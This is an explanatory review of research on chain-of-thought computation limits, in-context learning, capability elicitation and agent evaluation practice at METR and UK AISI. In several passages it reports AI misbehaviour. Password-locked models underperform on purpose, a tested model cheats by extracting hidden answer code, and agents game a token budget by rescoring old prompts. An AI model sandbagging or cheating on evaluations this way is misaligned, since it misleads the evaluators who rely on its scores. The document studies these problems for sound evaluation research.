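CoT(t(n)) is the set of problems that some transformer can solve with t(n) tokens. The left side means that if a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, solves a problem in t(n) steps, some transformer can solve it with t(n) tokens. In the proof, each token records one step of the machine, and the transformer looks back through its tokens to find what the machine last stored in each place. The right side means that a machine with roughly t(n) + log n cells of memory can solve any problem in CoT(t(n)).

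*Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (2023) proves a related limit for arithmetic. A transformer with any fixed number of layers will find some expressions too long to evaluate in one pass, even if its width grows polynomially with the length of the expression. The proof rewrites logical formulas as arithmetic expressions, so a transformer that could evaluate the arithmetic in one pass could also evaluate the formulas, which most researchers believe is impossible at fixed depth.

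*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) considers whether chain of thought helps by giving the model information or by letting it do more computation. Reasoning in a worked example could help by showing the model how to solve the problem, but an instruction to write intermediate steps also helps without showing it how. The paper proves that a transformer with T intermediate steps can compute any function that a circuit of size T can, which is a reason to think the steps themselves might matter.

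All these results are about what some transformer could do with ideal weights. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) instead ask what an already trained model can do without its reasoning. They define a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that any circuit of fixed depth and polynomial size can reach. They prove that no transformer, however it was trained, can exceed this ceiling if a tester replaces its chain of thought with text that doesn't depend on that chain of thought, such as filler.

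In their cleanest test, the model has to work out the combined effect of a sequence of rearrangements of five objects. There are 60 possible answers, so a guess is right 1 time in 60. On long sequences, a model that doesn't write out the running result can do no better than guessing. Small transformers that He and colleagues trained to write it out solved every length from 8 to 128. When the researchers erased this written chain at test time, accuracy fell to the guessing rate.

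On MATH-500 and AIME mathematics problems, erasing the chain of thought lowered the accuracy of open reasoning models by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling its sentences did not lower accuracy, but shuffling its tokens lowered it as much as erasing the whole chain. The models apparently needed readable intermediate results, but the order of those results no longer mattered once they were written. This evidence is weaker than the result for rearrangements, because nobody knows how many of these problems a model could, at best, solve in one pass. A model trained to reason at length may also answer badly without its reasoning, even if a different model could solve the same problem in one pass.

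### What the proofs leave open about agents

The limits on what a model can compute in a single pass depend on unproved, though widely believed, assumptions about complexity classes, for example that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹. They also describe what happens as inputs grow while the number of layers stays fixed. A household with a dozen cabinets has a fixed size, so a model with many layers may be able to handle it in one pass.

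The positive results need further assumptions. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction uses an idealised form of attention, the operation by which a transformer uses information from earlier tokens, and a slightly altered form of normalisation. It also shows only that suitable weights exist, not that training finds them. According to *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026), much of the theory covers what transformers can express, less of it covers what they can learn, and much of the experimental work uses small transformers trained for the purpose. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview, still places essentially all known results without chain of thought inside TC⁰, so the basic contrast between transformers with and without chain of thought remains.

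An act-only agent does not quite fit the theory either. It writes no reasoning, but the software feeds its commands and their results back to it. It makes at least 20 passes in succession over a 20-step task, so the single-pass limit applies to each choice of command, not to the whole attempt. However, commands make poor notes, because a command such as "Go to cabinet 2" records where the agent went but cannot include a plan.

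Many choices in ALFWorld also seem to need little serial computation. To pick the next cabinet, for example, the agent has to find one that is not in its record, and a model can do this search in parallel. This may partly explain why reasoning added only about two points to GPT-4.1 mini's success rate in Zhu, Hu and colleagues' basic setup.

A model can also fail a task that a transformer could do in a single pass. In Mouseli and Moayedi's test with locked files, the agent only had to count the changes to a lock and check whether the number was odd, which a fixed-depth circuit can do. Yet Qwen3-8B broke the rule far more often without reasoning than with it. The written steps supplied computation that this model did not do in one pass.

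Results on ordinary benchmarks roughly match the theory. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) reports that written reasoning helped only on benchmarks it classifies as requiring long serial computation, and not on the science questions in ARC-Challenge. But this classification is a judgement about how people or models would solve the questions, because a finite list of exam questions has no complexity class.

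### Do examples identify a task or teach one?

Theories of in-context learning disagree about whether worked examples trigger existing abilities or supply new information. On the Bayesian view, which Harding and Sharadin attribute to Xie and colleagues (2021), examples help the model work out which task it faces. If z stands for a possible task, the probability of an answer y to an input x is

P(y | examples, x) = Σ_z P(y | z, x) P(z | examples).

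The examples change P(z | examples), the probability the model gives each possible task, but not P(y | z, x), its skill at each one. Suppose the right task starts with a probability of 1%, and each example is five times as likely under that task as under the alternatives. Three examples raise the probability to 56%, and five raise it to 97%. Performance can therefore rise sharply even though the model has learned nothing new about how to do the task. No number of examples can identify a task the model does not already know.

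Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, found evidence for both task recognition and task learning. Task recognition can work even if the labels in the examples are wrong. Task learning means picking up a link between inputs and labels that was absent from the model's training. In classification tests with three families of models, recognition alone gave useful accuracy but did not improve with larger models or more examples. Task learning appeared in larger models and kept improving with more examples.

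Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, tracked the same two abilities during a model's original training and found that they compete, and that in-context learning is worse when the competition is stronger. A model's response to examples may therefore depend on how it was trained as well as on its size.

In classification, a score that stops rising after the first few examples suggests that the model is recognizing a task it could already do. That inference is riskier for agents. One household trajectory can contain every command a task needs, so an agent might learn them all from one example and gain nothing from a second. In Ruoss and colleagues' tests, extra demonstrations often made little difference because models had trouble applying them to new positions.

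A closer counterpart to Pan and colleagues' test would replace the simulator's command for heating with an invented word, such as "blick". An agent that uses the word correctly after one example must have learned it from the prompt. The agent would still rely on what it already knew to find an apple and carry it to the microwave. Worked examples probably help agents through a similar mix of recognition and learning that varies from task to task.

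### Abilities that researchers hid on purpose

Normally a tester cannot know whether a model that fails has a hidden ability. Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this problem by training models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a weaker model otherwise. They then trained the models further to try to recover the hidden performance without the password. The score with the password showed how much there was to recover.

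Good demonstrations worked best. On tasks with long answers, such as coding and mathematics problems, training on a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries much less information than a full solution. Training on one part of a subject usually restored performance on the other parts too. Demonstrations from a weaker model, Llama 7B, raised scores above its own but often left them well short of the scores reached with the password.

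Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, in which a model makes its own attempts and training makes the successful ones more likely. This recovered most of the hidden performance on code and code criticism, but worked less well on mathematics. The locked model imitated a weak model that was very bad at mathematics, so it rarely produced a correct solution to reinforce. Failure after reinforcement learning is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks an ability.

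These experiments compare kinds of training and provide little evidence about prompting. Greenblatt and colleagues made no special effort to protect their models against clever prompts, and they describe the models as poorly suited to testing such methods. For multiple-choice questions, they also trained the locked model to keep answering badly after a correct worked example. Ordinary models don't have this training, so an example's failure to help the locked model isn't evidence about worked examples in general.

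*Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) reports that prompting and further training each easily recovered the abilities in earlier models of this kind, so a method that succeeds on them has passed only an easy test. A better test model has to resist these attempts and still have the ability. If it might not still have the ability, a failure to recover it may mean that the training destroyed it.

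Abilities that an ordinary model fails to show may be harder to recover than abilities deliberately hidden behind a password. A locked model can follow one simple rule about the password, while an ordinary model may fail for reasons that depend on the context in complicated ways. Greenblatt and colleagues had also trained the strong behaviour shortly before hiding it, which may have made it unusually easy to recover. In a small experiment on sequences of simple functions, models that had never had the ability without the lock could still be unlocked, but they needed two to four times as much data as models that acquired the lock later.

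### How much information it takes

Bringing out an ability a model already has should take less training than teaching it a new one. Harding and Sharadin accept success after limited fine-tuning as indirect evidence that the original model had the ability, and they suggest measuring how hard it was to elicit by the amount of computation required.

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* measures how many parameters need training to close the gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95%, still a tiny share of the billions in a typical model. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) proposes comparing the model with control models that probably lack the behaviour, because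 some behaviours are easy to learn. If the control learns as quickly from as few parameters, quick learning is not evidence of a hidden ability.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, measure the information that a model absorbs from its training examples. Before each example, they record the model's loss, which is the number of bits needed to encode the right answer given the model's predictions. They then subtract the final model's average loss on new examples and add up the differences:

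EDL = Σ_i [ℓ(θ_{i−1}; x_i, y_i) − L_test(θ*)].

Here θ_{i−1} is the model just before it trains on example i, and θ* is the model at the end.

Suppose a model must choose among four answers and starts by guessing, with a loss of 2 bits per question. If one example permanently lowers the loss to 0.1 bits, the total loss above that final level is 1.9 bits. If the loss falls steadily to 0.1 bits over 1,000 examples, the total is about 950 bits. The starting and final scores are the same in both cases, so accuracy alone would not distinguish them. *Bits That Count* applies the measure to real models and reports that eliciting an ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level. In many cases, a few bits from a single example were enough to bring out a large part of a model's best performance.

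A small amount of information can still be new to the model. Donoway and colleagues show that a single example can remove much of the uncertainty about the rule behind the data, and that learning the answer format produces an early burst of improvement separate from any gain in ability. The apple agent might need only the word "heat", which is very few bits, and still have had no way to find it. By contrast, the small ReAct models that beat much larger prompted ones had trained on 3,000 trajectories, enough to teach new abilities as well as elicit existing ones.

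### Reinforcement learning and repeated attempts

Another way to look for existing ability is to give the model many attempts. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If c of n recorded attempts succeeded, the usual estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If a trained model solves problems that the original, or base, model never solves in a large number of attempts, training may have added an ability.

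*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), by Yue and colleagues, compared base models with models trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one or a few attempts, but the base models overtook them with many attempts. The base models could already produce the trained models' lines of reasoning. Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning made good reasoning more frequent without extending its range. Distillation, in which a model trains on the output of a stronger one, could add new patterns of reasoning.

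That conclusion depends on a generous standard for what a model can do. A model with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts, and on questions with short answers some of those successes will be guesses. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) therefore sets two thresholds, one below which success is practically impossible and one above which it is reliable. By this standard, training that raises success on a problem from 1% to 80% creates a reliable ability, although pass@k with a large k would barely change. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) disputes the conclusion more directly, arguing that reinforcement learning on a planned sequence of tasks can take a model beyond what its base model can do.

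*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) tried to rebuild reasoning models from their base models. The base model wrote the text, and an added component selected which of its existing kinds of reasoning to use at each point. For models trained by reinforcement learning, this recovered roughly 76% of the performance, which suggests that training mostly taught them when to use skills they already had. The result for distilled models was very different. The two training methods therefore seem to add different things, although the models they produce are all called "reasoning models".

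### Agents after reinforcement learning

Agents might gain more, because a search result can give them options that more sampling would never produce. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, tested this with Qwen2.5-7B in a ReAct loop with a search tool. They trained one copy by reinforcement learning and another to imitate expert trajectories, both on the same 200 questions. Each model had 64 attempts at every test problem. The table shows how many of 100 problems each solved at least once.

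| Type of problem | Base model | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no search | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 73 | 81 |

On the dependent searches, reinforcement learning gained five problems and lost one. Zhai and colleagues present this as a real expansion of what the agent can do, in contrast to the results on mathematics. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 22% of the time. Pooling both kinds of search question gives ten gained and two lost, which would occur by chance about 4% of the time. The clearest difference is between reinforcement learning and imitation training. On dependent searches, the agent trained by reinforcement learning solved nine problems that the imitation-trained agent missed, and the reverse happened only once.

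Sixty-four failures do not prove that the base model lacks an ability, because a model that solves a problem 1% of the time will fail all 64 attempts more often than not. Zhai and colleagues' own explanation is also compatible with the base model already having the ability. They conclude that reinforcement learning shifted probability towards strategies the base model already used and added few new ones. The base model assigned fairly high probability to the trained agent's searches, and less to its reasoning about the results. With a single attempt, the trained agent did slightly worse than the base model on dependent searches, at 33.5% against 36.3%.

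Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, found a more consistent gain on four benchmarks, including programming, database queries and a game about crossing a frozen lake. The trained agents stayed ahead of their base models as the number of attempts grew. But their lead shrank when the agents had only a few turns per attempt, and on some tasks the base models did better.

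To find out why, they compared the next actions of a base model and its trained version in identical situations. The trained model chose better in only 46.8% of the programming situations and 42.8% of those in the lake game. Immediately after a deliberately inserted mistake, those figures were 67.3% and 65.7%. When both models continued from such mistakes to the end of the task, the trained model succeeded in 38.5% of programming attempts and 51.3% of games, compared with 22.9% and 38.6% for the base model. The training had improved recovery from errors more than ordinary choices, which explains why the gain needed extra turns.

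Long tasks make it hard to say whether recovery of this kind is a new ability. Suppose a base model makes an acceptable choice at each of 20 steps with probability 0.7, and training raises this to 0.9. The base model completes the task in 0.08% of attempts and has a 5% chance of succeeding at least once in 64 attempts. The trained model completes it in 12% of attempts and is almost certain to succeed at least once in 64. The pass@64 results would suggest a new ability, even though the base model already made an acceptable choice at any given step more often than not.

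Zhu, Jin and colleagues report something similar for command-line tasks. The base model assigned the trained agent's individual actions almost as high a probability as its own, but it assigned the agent's successful attempts as a whole a far lower probability than the trained model did. They suggest that training improved how reliably the agent combines plausible actions. The evidence is only suggestive, because the probability of a whole attempt also includes the written reasoning, where small changes in style add up over thousands of tokens whether or not they affect the outcome.

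### Observations that separate the explanations

No single observation settles the matter, because each one has at least one other possible cause.

| Observation | Explanation it favours | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| A short instruction with no facts about the task helps as much as a worked example | Trigger | The instruction also makes the model write more steps |
| The unaided model sometimes succeeds over many attempts | Trigger | Lucky guesses |
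| Very little training brings out the ability, and a control model needs much more | Trigger | The model lacked one small fact that the control also lacked, along with other things |
| A plain list of commands or rules recovers the gain | Missing information | The list reminds the model of something it knew |
| The agent copies a false command from the example | Missing information | The model follows the prompt despite knowing better |
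| Real reasoning helps, filler of the same length does not, and the gap grows with the number of dependent steps | Computation | The reasoning repeats facts that the model would otherwise overlook |

Kojima and colleagues' gains from "Let's think step by step" cannot come from supplying missing information. The sentence makes the model write out its working, which could trigger an ability the model already had, give it extra computation, or both. The results on erased reasoning make extra computation a likely explanation for problems with many dependent steps.

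Much of the benefit of worked examples in the early ALFWorld tests seems to have come from supplying information the models lacked. They needed to be told the wording of commands and, in some cases, the procedure.

Among tests of agents, the one with locked files gives the best evidence that the reasoning works as computation, because neither filler nor a correct table of the locks could replace it. Chen and Chen's reminders of what the agent had already seen are closer to a trigger for existing ability, because they helped without adding new facts or needing a long calculation.

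## How evaluators and developers elicit agents in practice

Evaluators have to decide how much work to put into the prompt and the rest of the scaffold before they record a score. An agent looks weaker than it is if they do too little, but tuning the setup too much for one model, or for the test tasks themselves, also distorts the result.

### Post-training compared with scaffold work

In 2024 METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, compared two ways of improving an agent. One was OpenAI's post-training, the further training that turns a raw language model into one that follows instructions. The other was METR's own work on prompts, tools and extra computation. METR tested the agents on 195 tasks that it had not used in developing them, including programming puzzles, server repairs and GAIA questions.

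METR's simplest scaffold had a short prompt and tools for running Bash and Python commands. The most elaborate one added tools for browsing, editing files and structured reasoning. There, the model also proposed eight actions at every step, and a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, chose among them.

| Model | Scaffold | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Raw GPT-4 | Simplest | 5% ± 2 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 version | Simplest | 30% ± 6 |
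| GPT-4, June 2023 version | Most elaborate | 38% ± 6 |

METR estimates that post-training added 26 percentage points, about as much as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in the most elaborate scaffold. METR's own elicitation work added 8 points, which was not statistically significant. METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to improve an agent dramatically once the developer has competently trained the model for agent tasks.

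The figures are also consistent with a larger effect, though. The ranges in the table are 95% intervals. If the errors in the last two rows were independent, the interval for the 8-point gain would run from about −0.5 to 16.5 points. Both agents attempted the same tasks, so a paired calculation would probably give a narrower interval.

The estimated gain from post-training may be too high. The raw model needed a worked example in its prompt to act as an agent, and METR spent only a day or two on that prompt. Better examples might have closed part of the gap. METR also included some groups of tasks only after an agent based on GPT-4 Turbo had solved at least one of them, which could exaggerate differences between agents of about that strength.

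METR also ran the same model in two public scaffolds, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct from the LangChain software library. The model did noticeably worse in both than in METR's simplest scaffold. The ReAct version did very poorly until METR replaced its handling of long outputs and timeouts. Testers who use a public scaffold can therefore accidentally lower an agent's score by more than weeks of later tuning would raise it.

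Tuning has produced much larger gains elsewhere. Starace cites a 2025 forecasting study by Pimpale and colleagues in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of SWE-bench Verified with low elicitation and 62.2% with high elicitation. The possible gain depends on the benchmark and on how good the first scaffold was.

### Agents that stop with budget left

In 2026, a few general prompts and scaffold changes roughly doubled agents' scores on a set of optimisation tasks, at every budget tested. The agent, usually Claude Opus 4.6, had to write a prompt that made a smaller model produce poems that a hidden judge would rate highly. It could have sample poems scored, but each scoring used up part of a fixed budget. Without the added prompts and scaffold changes, agents with larger budgets had more poems scored but used a smaller share of their budget.

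The prompt told the agent that near-perfect results were possible, and advised it to try very different ideas and to compare good poems with bad ones. Agents with this prompt did better by learning more from each score, without using more scores. With the largest budget, they also wrote about 1.3 times as many tokens. With GPT-5.5 as the agent and a budget of 1,000 scores, just telling the agent that near-perfect results were possible raised the result from 0.133 to 0.412.

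Changes to the scaffold got agents to use more of the budget. The best one ended the run whenever the agent submitted an answer, then started a new agent with the previous agent's summary and files. Frequently condensing the context also worked well. Both helped even at budgets that agents already used almost fully, apparently because an agent with a short context kept analysing its results for longer.

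Simply demanding more effort from agents worked badly. When the software answered every submission with an instruction to work harder, agents in 13 of 15 runs eventually replied that they had run out of useful ideas, with over half their budget left on average. Other agents learned that they had to spend 95% of the budget before the final test, and used up the remainder by rescoring prompts they had already tried.

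Part of the gain from the prompt arguably came from a hint, because the researchers knew that a near-perfect solution existed, which someone with a new problem usually doesn't know. The scaffold changes contain no such information, so they are better evidence that agents stop short of what they can do. However, writing poems for an artificial judge is a narrow test, and the effect may be larger or smaller in other work.

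### Current practice at METR and the UK AI Security Institute

METR's main measure is the time horizon. An agent with a 50% time horizon of one hour succeeds half the time on tasks that take a human expert an hour. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) spent about two to three engineer-weeks on tuning for each of two models, OpenAI's o1 and the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They gave the other models the same scaffolding, with at most minor changes. They call their results a reasonable lower bound.

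A lack of tuning matters little for long-range forecasts if tuning would lengthen every model's horizon by the same factor. If horizons double every 218 days, as in the paper's example, measuring every horizon at half its true length makes the forecast date 218 days too late. The lack of tuning matters more when comparing o1 with a model that nobody tuned for.

METR has mostly used two scaffolds since then, ReAct and its own Triframe. In Triframe, copies of the model give advice, propose several actions and rate them before the software carries out the highest-rated one. Critics have suspected that the developers' own products would do much better. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tests this on two models by resampling the results many times and counting how often each scaffold does better.

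| Model | METR's scaffold | Developer's scaffold | Share of samples in which the developer's scaffold led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | ReAct | Claude Code | 50.7% |
| GPT-5 | Triframe | Codex | 14.5% |

Neither difference is significant. Claude's result is almost an exact tie, and GPT-5's slightly favors Triframe. Quadrupling Claude Code's token budget to 32 million barely changed its time horizon.

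The developers' scaffolds may suit this test poorly because they are designed for a user who checks on the work. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering further help, although no user was present. METR thinks that small changes, such as an instruction not to give up early, could moderately improve both products. Its preliminary results suggest that Opus 4.5 does better with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe, so METR compared each product with the scaffold that seemed better for its model.

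Other comparisons favour the developer's scaffold. Zhang, Xu and colleagues cite a SWE-bench Pro leaderboard on which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code. They also cite SWE-bench Verified scores for Grok 4 of 58.6% in SWE-agent and 72% to 75% in xAI's own scaffold. These scores come from different teams and settings, so the scaffold may not explain the whole difference. METR ran both sides of its comparison itself, but time horizons are too imprecise to reliably show a moderate gain.

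Evaluators also get help from developers. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI supplied a guide for outside assessors on setting up Codex, along with access to the model's raw chain of thought. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had run in its ReAct scaffold, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR treats those attempts:

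| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It believes the scaffold's prompts and the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats. Changing the prompt could therefore change the estimate even if the model solved no more tasks honestly.

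The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, introduced a checklist for its researchers in 2025. According to AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, the researchers establish a baseline, run a pilot, keep test data out of the tuning and fix obvious failures. They then try the prompting techniques that might help, including chain of thought, and record which ones don't help.

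By mid-2026 UK AISI had also stopped relying on one token budget. Its *More compute, more capability* reports that agents solved about 8% of the institute's narrow cybersecurity tasks only when they had budgets of 10 million tokens or more. For one recent model, the length of task it could complete 80% of the time rose from about 40 minutes at 2.5 million tokens to about four hours at 50 million. Newer models gained more from large budgets than older ones, so giving every model the same small budget understates the newest models' capabilities the most.

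More spending does not raise scores on every benchmark. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. METR (2026) suggests in a note on metrics that a raw score is enough if it hardly changes with spending, and that otherwise the metric has to take spending into account.

### The highest score or equal treatment

Safety testers try to find out what a capable user could get a model to do. Such a user will try many prompts and keep the one that works, so testers should do the same for each model. UK AISI also considers how much skill, specialist knowledge and computing power different kinds of misusers have, because a lone criminal could not build everything a well-funded group could. Its post *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* points out that a pass rate alone does not show how many more tasks an agent would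 solve with further engineering.

To compare models, evaluators must treat them equally, which can mean using the same scaffold, the same amount of tuning or the best known scaffold for each model. In Li and colleagues' results, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra attempted the same 63 command-line tasks in four scaffolds. The table shows how much the choice of rule changes the number of tasks that would be reported as solved.

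Suppose a tester with a limited budget tries two of the four scaffolds on both models and keeps each model's better result. The third row below averages these results over the six possible pairs of scaffolds.

| Rule | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Reported lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same scaffold, OpenHands | 36 | 31 | Claude by 5 |
| Same scaffold, PI | 19 | 38 | GPT by 19 |
| Equal tuning, two scaffolds tried | 30.3 | 35.8 | GPT by 5.5 |
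| Best of the four for each model | 36 | 38 | GPT by 2 |

Under equal tuning, Claude leads for only two of the six pairs, because only one of the four scaffolds suits it well. GPT does reasonably well in all four, which is useful to a developer with little time for tuning. The first row is the relevant one for a developer who already uses OpenHands. The last row matters most for a safety test, and a tester who had used only PI would have reported about half of what Claude could do.

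None of these rules is neutral. A shared scaffold was usually first built for a particular model. In its 2024 study, METR did most of its tuning on GPT-4 and then largely reused the same techniques with GPT-3.5 Turbo. It acknowledges that equal work on the older model might have narrowed the gap. Under the best-effort rule, by contrast, the result depends on how long the tester keeps looking for improvements. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its capacity is so limited that it may skip some models entirely.

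Zhang, Xu and colleagues accept two designs for comparing models. In a locked-harness test, evaluators run every model in the same fully described scaffold. In a factorial test, they run every model in every scaffold and report how much of the variation in results comes from the model and how much from the scaffold. The smallest factorial test has two models and two scaffolds, with the same tasks, grading and stopping rules throughout. It takes four sets of runs instead of the two needed with a locked harness, and it can show whether one model's lead depends on the scaffold.

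### Tuning on the test tasks

Reporting the best of several prompts can inflate a score considerably. Suppose a tester tries ten prompts on the same 50 tasks, and each prompt has a true success rate of 50%. The standard error of each score is 7.1 points. If the errors are independent, the best score will on average be about 61%, or 1.54 standard errors too high. An equally capable model tested with only one prompt would then appear 11 points worse on average. With 500 tasks, the bias falls to about 3.4 points. It is also smaller when the prompts tend to fail on the same tasks.

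The usual remedy is to tune the agent on one set of tasks and score it on another. METR based the procedure in its March 2024 guidelines on this split. The tester runs the agent on the development tasks, finds the most important causes of failure, tries to fix them and repeats. The agent attempts the test tasks only after this process is finished.

METR treats failures on the test tasks differently depending on their cause:

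- Some failures are spurious, such as a bug that cuts off the task instructions, or an agent that submits its answer unchecked with plenty of budget left. The tester should fix these even during the final test, by repairing the fault and rerunning the task or by counting the attempt as a success.
- Some seem to reflect a real limit, such as wrong reasoning about a difficult technical idea. The tester should try to fix these on the development tasks but let any that appear in the final test stand.
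- In others, the obvious fix would do harm elsewhere. An agent that checks every step may run out of tokens, but one that checks less will make more mistakes. The tester may treat these either way, provided that the fix does not fit only the development tasks.

Reading the records of failed attempts is therefore part of the measurement. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) cites evaluations in which errors in using tools accounted for more than half of the failed tasks. Many such errors could be spurious in METR's sense. But telling a spurious failure from a real one takes judgement, and METR describes its advice as informed guesses that it had not tested experimentally. Counting a failed attempt as a success also suits a safety test better than a ranking, where a generous ruling for one model is unfair to the others.

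A development score far above the test score suggests that the tuning has fitted the development tasks too closely. A developer whose model must stay below a danger threshold benefits from a low score, so in its guidelines METR treats a significant drop in the score after the tester excludes or repeats runs as a sign of gaming. METR also suggests testing the whole procedure on a model with a deliberately hidden ability.

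### How little benchmark papers disclose

Readers can check few of these things in a typical paper. In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) describe two reports that gave the same model scores about ten points apart on SWE-bench Verified. After an afternoon with both reports and the benchmark's code, they still could not tell which one to cite. They then scored what twelve papers disclosed, eight introducing agent benchmarks and four introducing older, single-question ones. Each field received 0 if the information was absent, 0.5 if partial and 1 if complete.

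| Information | Agent benchmarks | Older benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark version, subset and grader | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Scaffold and environment | 0.44 | Does not apply |
| Model and sampling settings | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Causes of failure | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Mean | 0.38 | 0.66 |

AgentBench scored highest of the eight at 0.70, partly because it includes a table of how attempts ended. SWE-bench and GAIA scored lowest, both at 0.20. None of the eight reported what it cost to run the agents.

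The mean of 0.38 is a rough figure. One auditor scored every paper once, and Moghadasi and Ghaderi expect that a second auditor could reasonably change two or three entries. Some of the standards are also strict. To get full marks for the scaffold, a paper has to identify the exact software image of the test environment by a code computed from the image's contents. Without that code, a paper that printed every prompt in full would still get 0.5 for the scaffold. The audit covers the papers that introduced the benchmarks, several of them from 2023, and not the reports in which developers now announce their scores.

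A larger survey suggests that papers often omit even basic facts about their evaluations. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) identified 18,574 papers that evaluate language models. Among those with full text available, only 18.4% stated when the evaluation took place. The date matters because a company can change a model without changing its name.

### What a report should state

No single international guidance document yet settles how to elicit agents. The best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), a network of government AI institutes, applies partly to agents but leaves scaffold design to other publications, including METR's protocol.

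Moghadasi and Ghaderi offer a template that a scaffold can fill in after each run, with fields for the system prompt, tools, step limit, sampling settings, cost and failures. Zhang, Xu and colleagues propose a "Harness Card", which also covers how the scaffold manages context, retries failed steps and checks the agent's work. Moghadasi and Ghaderi's template has no field for worked examples, reasoning effort or the amount of tuning, although all three can change a score.

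| Subject | What to state |
|---|---|
| Prompt | The full text, including tool descriptions and any instruction to reason |
| Worked examples | Their number, text and source, how the software chose them, and the check for overlap with the test |
| Reasoning | The effort level or token limit, and whether the model saw its earlier reasoning on later turns |
| Budget | Limits on tokens, steps, time and money, how many attempts reached each limit, and whether the score was still rising |
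| Tuning | Hours spent and prompts tried for each model, and the tasks used for tuning |
| Runs | Exact model version, dates, attempts per task and the rule for combining them |
| Failures | Counts by cause, the treatment of cheating, and every attempt that the tester repeated or excluded |

Most of this takes little effort to record. Moghadasi and Ghaderi added about 30 lines of code to each of two public scaffolds to save the settings at the end of every run. Such code cannot log the prompts a tester tried and abandoned beforehand, so the tester has to record those by hand, starting with the first prompt.
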